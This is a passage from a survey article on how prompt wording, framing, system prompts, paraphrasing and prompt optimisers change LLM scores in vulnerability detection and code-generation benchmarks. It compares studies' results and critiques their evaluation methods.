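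With all 20 direct prompts, GPT-3.5 classified more than half of the methods as vulnerable, whether "yes" meant vulnerable or safe. It was therefore biased towards the verdict "vulnerable" rather than towards answering "yes", a habit that survey researchers detect in people by inverting questions. Frozen CodeBERT seems instead to have favoured particular words.

Other models show different biases on other material. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five newer models with questions about English legal texts. When a choice between two options became a yes-or-no question about the first, the models chose the second option 31% to 203% more often. Braun concludes that they favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the results for "Do you disagree…?" suggest otherwise. Answering "no" to that question means choosing the first option, and all five models did so less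 often than in the original choice. They seem to have favoured rejecting the proposition in the question, whether that meant answering "yes" or "no".

Hinrichs and colleagues also tried their best-scoring prompts on two newer models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. F1 was between 0.62 and 0.70, and they conclude that these models differ little from the older ones. This is hard to judge because picking prompts by F1 favours those that make a model flag everything. With one of these prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder flagged all 147 methods on which it gave a verdict.

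### The same code in different surroundings

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, avoided having to interpret free text by requiring replies in a fixed format: YES or NO, a line number, a confidence level and an explanation of at most ten words. If a reply didn't fit the format, their program queried the model again. The format prevented the models from writing out their reasoning before the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have limited the models' performance.

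The study covered three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2) and five open ones (Qwen3 Coder Next, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3, LLaMA 3.3 and LLaMA 4 Maverick). The main test set was 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts from PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding and colleagues built with more careful labels. Another 970 Python and 1,242 Java functions were all vulnerable, so they measure only recall.

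The code stayed the same throughout, and only the text around it changed. Each change had a reassuring and an alarming version, and the researchers tried two variants of each:

- *Framing.* The prompt stressed either the benefit of recognising safe code or the damage from missing a vulnerability. In the other variant, it asked the model either to verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them.
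- *Author.* The code came from a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. In the other variant, it came from a long-time contributor or a first-time one.
- *Earlier verdict.* An automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. In the other variant, the code had passed or not passed the checks before a merge.

Shahriar and colleagues measured susceptibility as the difference in recall between the two versions, divided by the model's recall with a neutral prompt. This relative difference averaged 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. In absolute terms, the two kinds of framing changed recall on the C and C++ functions by an average of 25 and 20 percentage points. Of the 144 differences in recall, 133 were statistically significant.

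When told that an earlier analysis had marked the code SAFE, LLaMA 4 Maverick flagged 81.71% of the vulnerable functions and 80.51% of the harmless ones. When told that the analysis had marked it VULNERABLE, the model flagged 90.95% and 89.79%. Recall rose by more than nine points and F1 rose from 62.4% to 65.2%, but discrimination, the difference between the two flagging rates, was 1.20 points with SAFE and 1.16 with VULNERABLE. On a balanced test set, accuracy is 50% plus half the discrimination, so it was 50.6% both times.

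Most of the other results follow the same pattern:

| Model | Emphasis or request in the prompt | Recall | False positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | Benefit of recognising safe code | 69.05% | 67.05% | 2.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | Damage from a missed vulnerability | 90.53% | 88.74% | 1.8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | Benefit of recognising safe code | 10.57% | 6.90% | 3.7 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | Damage from a missed vulnerability | 45.52% | 43.65% | 1.9 |
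| Mistral Small 3 | Neutral | 81.59% | 83.06% | −1.5 |
| Mistral Small 3 | Damage from a missed vulnerability | 80.60% | 69.86% | 10.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | Verify that the code follows guidelines | 66.20% | 80.97% | −14.8 |

Across all models and changes, each extra point of recall came with 0.994 extra points of false positive rate, and the correlation between the two was 0.965. Precision mostly stayed between 49% and 55%. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the surrounding text makes a model more or less likely to flag code without making it better at recognising vulnerabilities.

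Mistral is an exception. Compared with the neutral prompt, the warning about missed vulnerabilities cut its false positive rate by 13 points and lowered recall by only one. The study's measure of usefulness excludes this case because it considers only wordings that raise recall. With the request to verify guidelines, Mistral flagged harmless functions much more often than vulnerable ones. With 435 functions per class, discrimination has a standard error of about three points, so Mistral's −14.8 discrimination is hard to attribute to the choice of functions. These two results were picked from about a hundred, and a fault in one run could have produced either of them. But they are a reason to check discrimination for each wording instead of assuming that it never changes.

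An earlier verdict can also make a model worse at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. Changing that verdict from SAFE to VULNERABLE raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall by 28 points and its false positive rate by 32.

### Whether the shift is a mistake

Shahriar and colleagues regard these shifts as cognitive biases like those psychologists have found in people. They consider the objection that a junior author or an alarming report is real information that could justify a closer look. They answer that a closer look at harmless code would find nothing, so the false positive rate should not rise.

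That holds only if close inspection shows whether the code is vulnerable. A reviewer who can barely tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones has to rely on other evidence, and a credible report of a vulnerability is a reason to suspect either kind. A reviewer who hears that false alarms delay the whole team may also reasonably flag less. Some of the shifts could therefore be sensible responses to the prompt, even though the reports in the experiment were invented. Either way, recall under a single wording depends on both the model's ability to detect vulnerabilities and how readily it flags code.

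The explanations that came with the verdicts are stronger evidence for Shahriar and colleagues' view. GPT 5.2 unexpectedly flagged more code when the prompt attributed it to the security expert. It flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had passed with both the neutral prompt and the junior author, which counts as nine more correct answers. But it identified the real flaw in only two of them, was partly right about two more, and was wrong about five. In one case, it reported a pointer error that did not exist, while the real problem was that duplicate names in the input could crash the program.

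Averages can also hide shifts that cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same recall with the expert and the junior author, but it flagged 12 vulnerable functions only with the junior author and 15 others only with the expert.

Prompt wording that carries no information about the code can still change the details of a model's answer. In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 to name the type of weakness in 397 pieces of code. They worded the request in four ways, from ordinary review language to dense security vocabulary, and set the model to always choose its most probable output. Compared with the ordinary wording, the other three changed the named type in 28% to 33% of cases.

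Some of these changes made the answers worse. In a related test by Li, Qiu and colleagues, Gemma named the correct type of weakness 23.00% of the time with neutral wording. This fell to 17.25% when the prompt added that the review was authorised, and to 17.50% when it used security terms. Refusals don't explain the drop, since about 97% of the replies were usable. The test scored types of weakness rather than yes-or-no verdicts, so it did not measure false alarms. But it shows that a model can keep answering "vulnerable" while the weakness it names changes with the wording.

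### Missing context and weak tests

In all the yes-or-no tests above, the models saw only a single function. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that this makes the models look much weaker than they are. In one example, a function adds up message lengths in a variable that is too small, so a message over 64 KB makes the program write outside its memory. The developers fixed it by using a larger type. GPT-4o still flagged the fixed version, and its stated reason was that a helper function called `erealloc` might fail and return nothing. `erealloc` actually stops the program when it fails, but the model couldn't know that without seeing its code. GPT-4o also flagged the original version, for a reason unrelated to the real flaw. A yes-or-no test would mark its answer on the original as correct and its answer on the fixed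 version as wrong, but neither mark would reflect how well the model had reasoned.

GPT-3.5's replies in the Java study fit this argument. Six of its best prompts produced 40 replies without a verdict, and Hinrichs and colleagues found that 31 of these contained a request for more context.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Given only the function, most models were 50% to 55% accurate, close to guessing. They then added the code of the functions it calls, the definitions of its types and other related material, about 13,000 tokens on average. They also changed the scoring. A correct "vulnerable" verdict counted only if the explanation identified the real flaw, and a fixed function counted as a false alarm only if the model reported the flaw that the developers had removed. If the model reported something else, the program prompted it to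 ignore that and look again, up to four times. GPT-4o judged the explanations, and its judgments matched a human check in 91 of 99 cases.

Under these conditions the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy with a precision of nearly 80%. On balanced data, this implies a recall of about 45% and a false positive rate of about 11%. The difference between these two rates, a discrimination of 34 points, is far better than any result in the tests on single functions.

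It is less clear how much of this comes from context, because the new scoring could produce a gain on its own. If a model flagged both versions of every function, naming the real flaw in the vulnerable version and an unrelated one in the fixed version, ordinary scoring would give it 50% accuracy and a discrimination of zero. The new scoring could give it 100%, even without added context. The prompts also described the type of weakness to look for and marked the statements connected with the known flaw, hints that a reviewer of new code wouldn't have. Both versions in a pair got the same hints, so the comparison between them is fair, but the task is easier than finding a flaw from scratch.

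Even so, the new scoring is arguably the better measure. A developer wants to know whether a particular flaw exists, and the answer "vulnerable" alone is little help. The new scoring also suits paired data, where the two versions may differ by one word and the fixed version may well have other undiscovered flaws.

Missing context can't explain why one sentence raised GPT 5.2's recall by 21 points, because the context was equally absent under every wording. But it may explain why the models' answers changed so easily. Shahriar and colleagues found that a change of author shifted recall by 17.0 points on average for flaws that require following a program's logic, such as using memory after it has been released, but by only 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. An earlier verdict shifted recall by 16.8 and 10.5 points, respectively. If wording matters most where the evidence in the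 code is weakest, then adding context should reduce the influence of wording. Testing this would require varying context and wording together, which none of these studies did.

### Finding vulnerabilities in real software

With a neutral prompt, six of the eight models in Shahriar and colleagues' study scored between −1.5 and 4.7 points on discrimination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly 12, calculated from its recall and precision. Judged by these figures alone, chat models seem almost useless for security work.

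Their record on real software is very different. Shahriar and colleagues also mention that Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model of the same generation as Sonnet 4.6, discovered 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic has released more capable models since, so this example probably understates what current models can find.

Scores on isolated functions and lists of vulnerabilities confirmed in complete projects measure different things. In a complete project, a model can look up what a helper function does, and someone can test a suspected flaw by trying to trigger it. A list of confirmed vulnerabilities also leaves out false alarms and the flaws the model missed, so it gives neither a false positive rate nor a recall. It does show that a model can find serious vulnerabilities that people had overlooked, and a score near 50% on isolated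 functions doesn't contradict that.

Prompt wording still matters in practice because the tester doesn't control all of it. Review tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit give the model the title and description of a proposed change along with the code. A false positive rate measured on functions alone may therefore not hold for the same model inside one of these tools, because contributors describe their changes in different ways.

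## Models asked to write code

In the vulnerability tests, wording mostly changed how readily a model flagged code, and a model could score well by giving the same answer every time. That isn't possible in programming tests, where the model writes a program from a task description and a script runs it on test cases. If wording still changes the score, the reason can't be a bias towards one of two verdicts.

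The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of problems for which the model's first program passes every test. To reduce the effect of luck, testers often generate n programs per problem, count the c that pass, and average c/n over the problems. *StoryCoder* (2026) gives the general formula for k attempts:

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the chance that at least one program passes when k are drawn from the n. If 10 of 20 programs pass, pass@1 is 50% but pass@10 is almost 100%.

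A model that wrote the same program every time would score close to zero, because a program that sorts a list fails the tests for nearly every other task. Something like the verbalizer remains, though, because a script has to find the program in the model's reply before running it. A new prompt can therefore lower pass@1 for three reasons:

- *Incomplete description:* the prompt leaves out something that the tests check.
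- *Unusable output:* the program is right, but the script can't extract it or run it.
- *Worse solution:* the description is complete and the program runs, but it is wrong.

Only a worse solution means that the wording affected how well the model programs.

### Ten prompts for circuit design

In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) had 18 models write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Seven were commercial and eleven were open, and four of the open models had extra training in Verilog. One benchmark, Verilog Eval v2, simulates each circuit on a fixed set of inputs. The other, VeriThoughts, uses formal methods to check that the circuit matches a reference for every possible input.

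The researchers used five prompts, each with and without three worked examples, and generated 20 programs per task under each condition. One prompt was the benchmark's own. A structured prompt required the reply in fixed fields, and a variant added a field for reasoning. In the other two, the model first rewrote the specification to make it clearer and then worked from its own version, again with or without a reasoning step. These are some of the pass@1 scores on VeriThoughts without worked examples:

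| Model | Benchmark's prompt | Structured | Structured, reasoning | Rewritten | Rewritten, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 93.6% | 91.1% | 79.8% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 95.5% | 95.3% | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 67.3% | 24.9% | 73.8% | 54.6% | 59.0% |
| VeriThoughts-7B | 76.4% | 43.3% | 23.8% | 32.4% | 14.6% |

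The prompt changed the models' ranking. Among the seven commercial models, GPT-5 mini ranked first with the benchmark's prompt, fourth with the structured prompt and last with the rewritten specification. Gemini 3 Pro rose from sixth to first with the structured prompt.

Collini and colleagues traced GPT-5 mini's 41-point drop to unusable output rather than a loss of ability. After rewriting the specification, the model tended to add a testbench (extra code that exercises the circuit), which made the evaluation fail. Once the researchers removed the testbench automatically, the model scored about as well as with the other prompts. Even before that, its pass@10 was 92.2%, only five points below the score with the benchmark's prompt, so at least some replies were usable for most tasks.

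They give no such diagnosis for the other models, but the scores suggest a similar one for two of them. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 lost 42 points when it had to fill in fixed fields and gained 49 when the format included a field for reasoning. The model's ability to design circuits is unlikely to have changed that much, so the plain format probably produced replies that the script couldn't use. Gemini 3 Pro gained as much from three worked examples (95.6%) as from the structured format (95.5%), and no more from both together. The examples and the format both show what a reply should look like without adding information about the task.

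Claude Sonnet 4's fall to 70.3% is harder to explain. The model may have dropped or changed a requirement when it rewrote the specification, which would make this a case of incomplete description. But on Verilog Eval, the same procedure raised its score from 67.2% to 70.1%. VeriThoughts-7B, one of the models with extra training, scored lower with every prompt other than the plain one. Collini and colleagues think its training tied it to one format and made it worse at following other instructions, but the scores don't distinguish failed programs that were wrong from those that were only in the wrong form.

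Adding worked examples to the benchmark's prompt also had very different effects. On VeriThoughts, it cut the score of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 62.9% to 7.0% but raised that of the 14-billion-parameter version from 57.9% to 69.1%.

Finally, the researchers tried GEPA, a genetic search in which a language model revises prompts based on their results. They ran it for Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4.1 nano, starting from the structured prompt with reasoning, and found no clear gain on either benchmark. A larger search produced more detailed prompts but no better scores. They conclude that prompts can't supply hardware knowledge that a model lacks.

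That explanation fits Verilog Eval better than VeriThoughts. On VeriThoughts, Qwen2.5-14B had a pass@1 of 60.4% and a pass@10 of 94.3% before the search, so it could solve nearly all the tasks, though not reliably. A good prompt had plenty of room to help. The search may have been unable to identify one because the original run had only 25 validation problems, so each problem counted for four percentage points.

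### Five system prompts

A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, wrote five, starting with the shortest and adding one rule each time. The shortest told the model only that it was a skilled code generator and should write an executable method. The added rules told the model to follow the given function signature (its name, inputs and output type), handle invalid inputs, think step by step in private, and cover enough edge cases to pass all likely tests.

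They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 230 Java and 230 Python problems. Each model worked without examples, with three fixed examples, or with the three examples most similar to the problem. These are pass@1 scores for Java when the model always chose its most probable output:

| Model and examples | Basic | + signature | + invalid inputs | + reasoning | + edge cases |
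|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, none | 32.6% | 35.7% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Qwen 32B, none | 37.4% | 37.4% | 41.7% | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 39.6% | 42.2% | 37.8% | 40.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, fixed | 29.6% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 33.0% |
| Qwen 32B, fixed | 7.0% | 17.0% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed | 14.4% | 20.4% | 25.2% | 26.1% | 29.6% |

Without examples, GPT-OSS-20B scores highest with three of the five system prompts and Qwen 32B with the other two. Most of the differences from the basic prompt could be due to chance. Across both languages and all four models, only four of 32 comparisons with that prompt were statistically significant. Three were drops for the smallest model and one was a gain for the largest Qwen model, all in Java.

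Adding examples had a much larger effect. With the basic prompt, three fixed examples lowered Qwen 32B's score from 37.4% to 7.0%. With the examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter version outscored it under all five system prompts. In Python, the same change lowered Qwen 32B's score by less than one point.

Cheng and Mastropaolo kept the problem descriptions the same, so no requirement went missing. They also removed stray labels, such as "java" in front of the code, that would have stopped correct programs from running. But they report only pass rates, not how many programs compiled, so their results can't fully separate unusable output from worse solutions. By itself, the rule about signatures recovered ten of the 30 points that Qwen 32B had lost. Perhaps the examples had led the model to copy their method names or input types, in which case a correct algorithm could fail because the tests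 couldn't call it.

On one problem, the prompt changed Qwen 32B's guesses about code it couldn't see, and passing was a poor measure of how sound the program was. The task was to read a stream of data into a buffer that belongs to a larger Java class, and the model passed with only one of the five prompts. The passing program differed from one of the failures by a single line, in which the failing version reset a variable called `position` that the official solution doesn't use. The passing program also relied on reading the whole stream in one go, which can fail with real streams. Another version used the sounder method of reading in a loop until the end, but it set a different variable that the official solution doesn't use, and it failed.

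### Paraphrased problems

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, changed the problem statements themselves. They used 164 short Python problems from HumanEval and 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, and made three altered versions of nearly every problem. One removed a single requirement, one used vaguer synonyms and new names for functions and variables, and one added typing and formatting errors. Ten models attempted each version once. The average changes in pass@1, in percentage points, were:

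| Alteration | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and new names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

HumanEval describes a task in a sentence or two, so a model may be unable to infer a requirement that has been removed. LiveCodeBench also gives limits, input formats and worked samples, from which a model can often recover the missing requirement. The vaguer wording barely changed the ranking of the ten models on HumanEval and did not change it on LiveCodeBench.

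To isolate the effect of paraphrasing, the researchers also reworded the HumanEval descriptions while keeping the original function names. Score changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for StarCoder2-15B to a gain of 1.2 for DeepSeek-Coder-33B, with an average loss of about four points. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 95.7% to 96.3% with the paraphrase and fell to 89.0% only when the functions were also renamed. Akli and colleagues suggest that names can act as cues for memorised solutions. Renamed functions may also have failed because tests normally call a function by its name. The researchers left the tests and scoring scripts unchanged, and they don't explain how these could call a renamed function.

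On HumanEval, the number of programs that ran helps to separate unusable output from wrong results. With vaguer words and new names, Claude solved 11 fewer problems although only one more program failed to run, so most of its failing programs ran and gave wrong results. GPT-5 mini solved 12 fewer, and ten more of its programs failed to run, so unusable output could explain most of its drop. For LiveCodeBench, the reported share of programs that ran is always 0.1 points above the share that passed. That would mean almost every program that ran was correct, so these figures can't separate the two causes.

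Average scores on LiveCodeBench barely changed, but results on many individual problems did. With the vaguer wording, GPT-5 mini solved 62 problems it had failed and failed 62 it had solved. Akli and colleagues argue that some original wordings had misled the models. In one example, deleting the upper limit on road length led a model to the right shortest-route algorithm. They also cite as evidence 69 problems that at least two models solved only after the rewording.

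If each model's gains had fallen on random problems, about 58 would have been shared by two or more models. For removed requirements, about 31 shared problems would be expected by chance, and the researchers found 27. Some of the changes might have occurred without a new prompt. The researchers say that repeating a run gives identical results, but Collini and colleagues note that users can't set the sampling parameters of OpenAI's reasoning models, so GPT-5 mini might have gained and lost some problems with the same prompt.

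Rewording can turn passes into failures as well as failures into passes, which matters for any method that rewords only the problems a model has failed. *From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli and colleagues, 2026) used a genetic search to find rules for restating problems without adding information, such as writing "1 ≤ n" in words. Applied to a frozen model's failures on LiveCodeBench, the rules turned up to 21.6% into passes. In the other study, just making the wording vaguer turned about 12% of GPT-5 mini's failures into passes. Part of the gain may therefore come from having another try, and the result doesn't count the losses that rewording would cause on problems the model had already solved.

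How results are summarized can also make the same sensitivity look small or large. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) replaced words with synonyms and reported a worst-case score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every altered version. By this measure, the code model Magicoder dropped from 63% to 36% in Java. A worst-case score falls even when the wording has no effect on average. For example, a model with an independent 90% chance of solving each of five versions would solve all five only 59% of the time.

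Faulty problem descriptions lower scores far more than paraphrased ones do. According to *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the original HumanEval problems but 6.7% when the descriptions contradicted themselves. The share of programs that ran but gave wrong results rose from 24% to 89%. About 96% of the programs therefore still ran, compared with 98% before, so programs that failed to run explain almost none of the drop. A program can follow one half of a contradictory description and fail tests based on the other, so the drop does not show that GPT-4 programmed worse.

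### Larger models and reasoning models

The studies differ on whether larger models cope better with unclear descriptions. *When Prompts Go Wrong* reports that they do, but Akli, Cordy and colleagues found no consistent advantage. In their tests, removing a requirement from HumanEval problems lowered the scores of GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which they class as reasoning models, by 9.7 points each, compared with 7.9 points for CodeLlama-7B. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a model that solves 37% of the problems has fewer points to lose than one that solves 96%. And if the missing requirement can't be inferred from the rest of the text, a stronger model can't recover it either.

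Paraphrases that keep the function names are a fairer test of whether larger models are less sensitive to wording, and the results are mixed. The larger model's score changed less in the Qwen and DeepSeek families, but CodeLlama-34B lost 9.7 points while CodeLlama-7B lost 2.4. Results were also mixed among reasoning models, with GPT-5 mini losing 5.4 points and Claude gaining 0.6.

Strong models seem to respond little when only the emphasis of a prompt changes. *COMPASS* (2025) gave models the same programming tasks with prompts that stressed different goals, such as correctness or efficiency. OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2 for correctness when the prompt stressed correctness and 70.9 when it stressed efficiency. Collini and colleagues found that commercial models were less sensitive to the structured format than small open ones. But a capable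 model can still lose half its score by doing more than the script was written to handle, as GPT-5 mini did with its testbenches.

The effect of the prompt also depends on the task. *TREAT* (2025) used several prompts for each of a range of coding tasks. Results varied noticeably across prompts for vulnerability detection, code review and test writing, but were fairly stable for code translation and code reasoning. Scoring a model by running its output therefore doesn't guarantee stable results, since tests are also code.

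For current coding agents, which edit whole projects, missing information in a request may matter more than its wording. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced the original descriptions of 381 programming tasks with requests like those real users write. The share of tasks solved fell from 53.9% to 45.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 49.7% to 41.6% for the smaller V4 Flash. The larger model still solved more tasks, but its score fell by about as much. Both models lost more than ten percentage points on bug fixes and about five on new features. Realistic requests can differ from the originals in both style and content, so the overall drop doesn't show how much missing information contributed.

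## A public leaderboard re-scored with optimised prompts

Public leaderboards usually give every model the same prompt and rank them by the results. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (first posted in November 2025), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues re-scored part of one such leaderboard, Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). They ran six frozen models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. Three benchmarks cover general reasoning and knowledge (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K) and four cover medicine (MedCalc-Bench, Medec, HeadQA and MedBullets).

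None of the seven is about code, but the study is still relevant to code models because it compares a prompt search with simply letting the model reason, which GenAP's experiments didn't do. Most of the questions also have many possible answers, so a prompt can't raise the score much by pushing a model towards one of them.

### How the optimisers work

The searches came from DSPy, a programming library that treats a prompt as a form with slots. One slot holds the instruction and others hold *demonstrations*, which are solved examples. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, describe both methods that Aali and colleagues used. The simpler one is BFRS (bootstrap few-shot with random search):

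1. Run the model on training questions with a plain prompt.
2. Wherever the final answer is right, keep the question and everything the model wrote as a possible demonstration.
3. Put a random set of these demonstrations into the prompt and score it on validation questions.
4. Repeat with other random sets and keep the one with the highest score.

MIPRO also searches for an instruction. A language model reads a summary of the data and some successful answers, then writes several candidate instructions. MIPRO tries combinations of instructions and demonstration sets, scoring each on a small random batch of questions. After each trial, it updates a statistical estimate of which choices score well and uses it to pick the next combination. It periodically scores the leading combinations on the full set. Aali and colleagues ran a later version, MIPROv2, with 13 trials and BFRS with 16. They limited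 both methods to three demonstrations per prompt.

Step 2 would be risky for defect prediction because there are only two possible answers, so a model that guesses is right about half the time. The search would then collect demonstrations that have the correct verdict but worthless reasoning.

GEPA, which Collini and colleagues tried on circuit design, makes more use of the errors. The program, described in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), runs a prompt on a few training questions and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any explanatory text, such as a compiler's error messages. A language model reads all this and rewrites the instruction. If the new prompt does better on the same questions, the program scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool of prompts it can build on. To keep different strategies in use, the program builds on prompts that are the best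 so far on some individual question, as well as the one with the best average.

### Keeping the test questions apart

Aali and colleagues took demonstrations from training questions and compared prompts on separate validation questions, at most 100 per benchmark. HELM's scripts then scored the chosen prompt on the test questions. They write that neither optimiser was given the test questions.

Judging by the paper's question counts, the optimisers may have worked with test questions from two benchmarks. MedBullets has 246 training and 62 validation questions, which add up to 308, exactly the number of test questions. For GPQA, the training and validation questions add up to 448 and the test set has 446, although the standard GPQA set contains only 448 questions in total. Any overlap would have raised the optimisers' scores, but probably not by much, since each prompt contained three demonstrations.

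### Scores and ranks

The averages below cover all seven benchmarks, and the first column of figures covers all six models. The averages for individual optimisers are calculated from each model's published scores.

| Prompt | Six models | o3 Mini | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's own | 60.5% | 70.9% | 47.8% |
| Same instruction in DSPy's format | 61.4% | 73.2% | 49.3% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 72.7% | 59.0% |
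| BFRS | 66.5% | 73.1% | 60.3% |
| MIPROv2 | 66.2% | 73.1% | 60.4% |

Together, the two optimisers average 66.3%. The paper's headline gain of 6% is slightly larger than the table suggests because it uses the method that scored best on the test questions for each model.

With each model's best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. One reversal was between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

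| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's own | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| Same instruction in DSPy's format | 84.6% | 77.3% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 90.7% | 83.1% |
| BFRS | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| MIPROv2 | 89.8% | 83.5% |

Gemini led by 29 of the 1,000 problems with HELM's prompt and trailed by 73 when the same instruction was laid out differently. It solved 67 fewer problems with the new layout. Unusable output may well be the cause, as with GPT-5 mini's testbenches, but Aali and colleagues don't diagnose it. GPT-4o's lead of 76 problems with step-by-step reasoning is too large to be chance.

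Other reversals are weaker. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt but trailed by 78.4% to 80.6% when each model had its best prompt. The original lead was eight questions out of 1,000, which was too small to tell which model was better.

Choosing each model's best prompt on the test questions introduces some selection bias, but the rank changes don't depend on it. Giving every model the step-by-step prompt changes the order on the same five benchmarks. Even a small improvement can change the order, though, since moving the instruction into DSPy's format raised the average by only 0.9 points and also changed the order on five of seven benchmarks. The choice of prompt mattered a good deal for claims such as "the best model at school mathematics", but across all seven benchmarks together, the six models finish in the same order with all five methods.

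### Searching or reasoning

The models scored 5.8 points higher with the optimised prompts than with HELM's prompt. Letting them write out some reasoning before they answered accounts for 4.8 of those points, the new format for 0.9 and the optimisers' search for about 0.1.

Two further results support this reading. The instruction to reason didn't help o3 Mini, which reasons before answering regardless of the prompt. The instruction helped most on questions that require working something out. On MedCalc-Bench, where the model calculates a value from a patient's notes, the six-model average rose from 17.6% with HELM's prompt to 27.6% with the instruction. On HeadQA, which mostly tests medical knowledge, the average rose from 86.9% to 88.2%.

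Aali and colleagues also ran both optimisers without reasoning on MedCalc-Bench. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% across HELM's prompt and the two optimised ones, compared with 21.7% across the three prompts with reasoning. Since HELM's prompt scored 4.7%, the two optimised prompts must have averaged about 10.7%, less than the 11.5% that the new format achieved without any search.

Searching for better prompts may still be useful. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, Qwen3 4B rose from 65.4% to 75.3% with reasoning and then to 78.8% with MIPROv2. But the validation sets were small, which makes it hard to compare prompts accurately, so the search may well pick a bad one. On MMLU-Pro, the optimisers had only 35 questions for training and 35 for validation, and MIPROv2 chose a prompt with which Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5%, twelve points below the plain step-by-step prompt.

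GEPA's results are mixed too. Agrawal and colleagues report a total gain of 13% over their starting prompts, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2. When Aali and colleagues ran GEPA on MMLU-Pro, the six models averaged about 70%, more than with HELM's prompt (65%) but less than with the step-by-step prompt (72%).

A likely reason for the difference is that some tasks have rules that the starting prompt leaves out. In one of GEPA's tests, the model had to write a second search query after reading the first one's results, and the starting prompt hardly explained how. The optimised prompt told it to look for connected subjects that the first search had missed. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues likewise found that optimising the instruction matters more when a task has conditional rules. On Devign, the unstated rules would include quirks of the labelling, such as a possible link between the labels and function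 length. GEPA might find these quirks too, but it would have to write them in plain English, where a reader could spot them, unlike GenAP's "proximity", which a reader can't interpret.

### Averaging over many prompts

Because a prompt's wording affects scores, evaluators can either search for the best prompt or use many prompts and report how the scores are distributed.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested ten random prompt formats on each of 53 tasks, changing only formatting such as capital letters, colons and line breaks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. If one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two with a different format. The paper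 recommends reporting the range of scores instead of a single one.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, turned from formatting to paraphrases. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, 6.5 million model answers in all. On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatically written paraphrases, they found two wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. They argue that the right summary depends on who is asking. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, add the low end of the distribution:

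| Summary | Suited to | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | An application with one fixed prompt, or an estimate of what a model can do | Rises with the number of prompts tried, and needs fresh data to confirm it |
| Mean or median | Comparing models without favouring the wording that suits one of them | Depends on which prompts are in the set |
| Worst prompt, or the lowest 5% | A product whose users write their own prompts | One prompt with unreadable replies can decide it |

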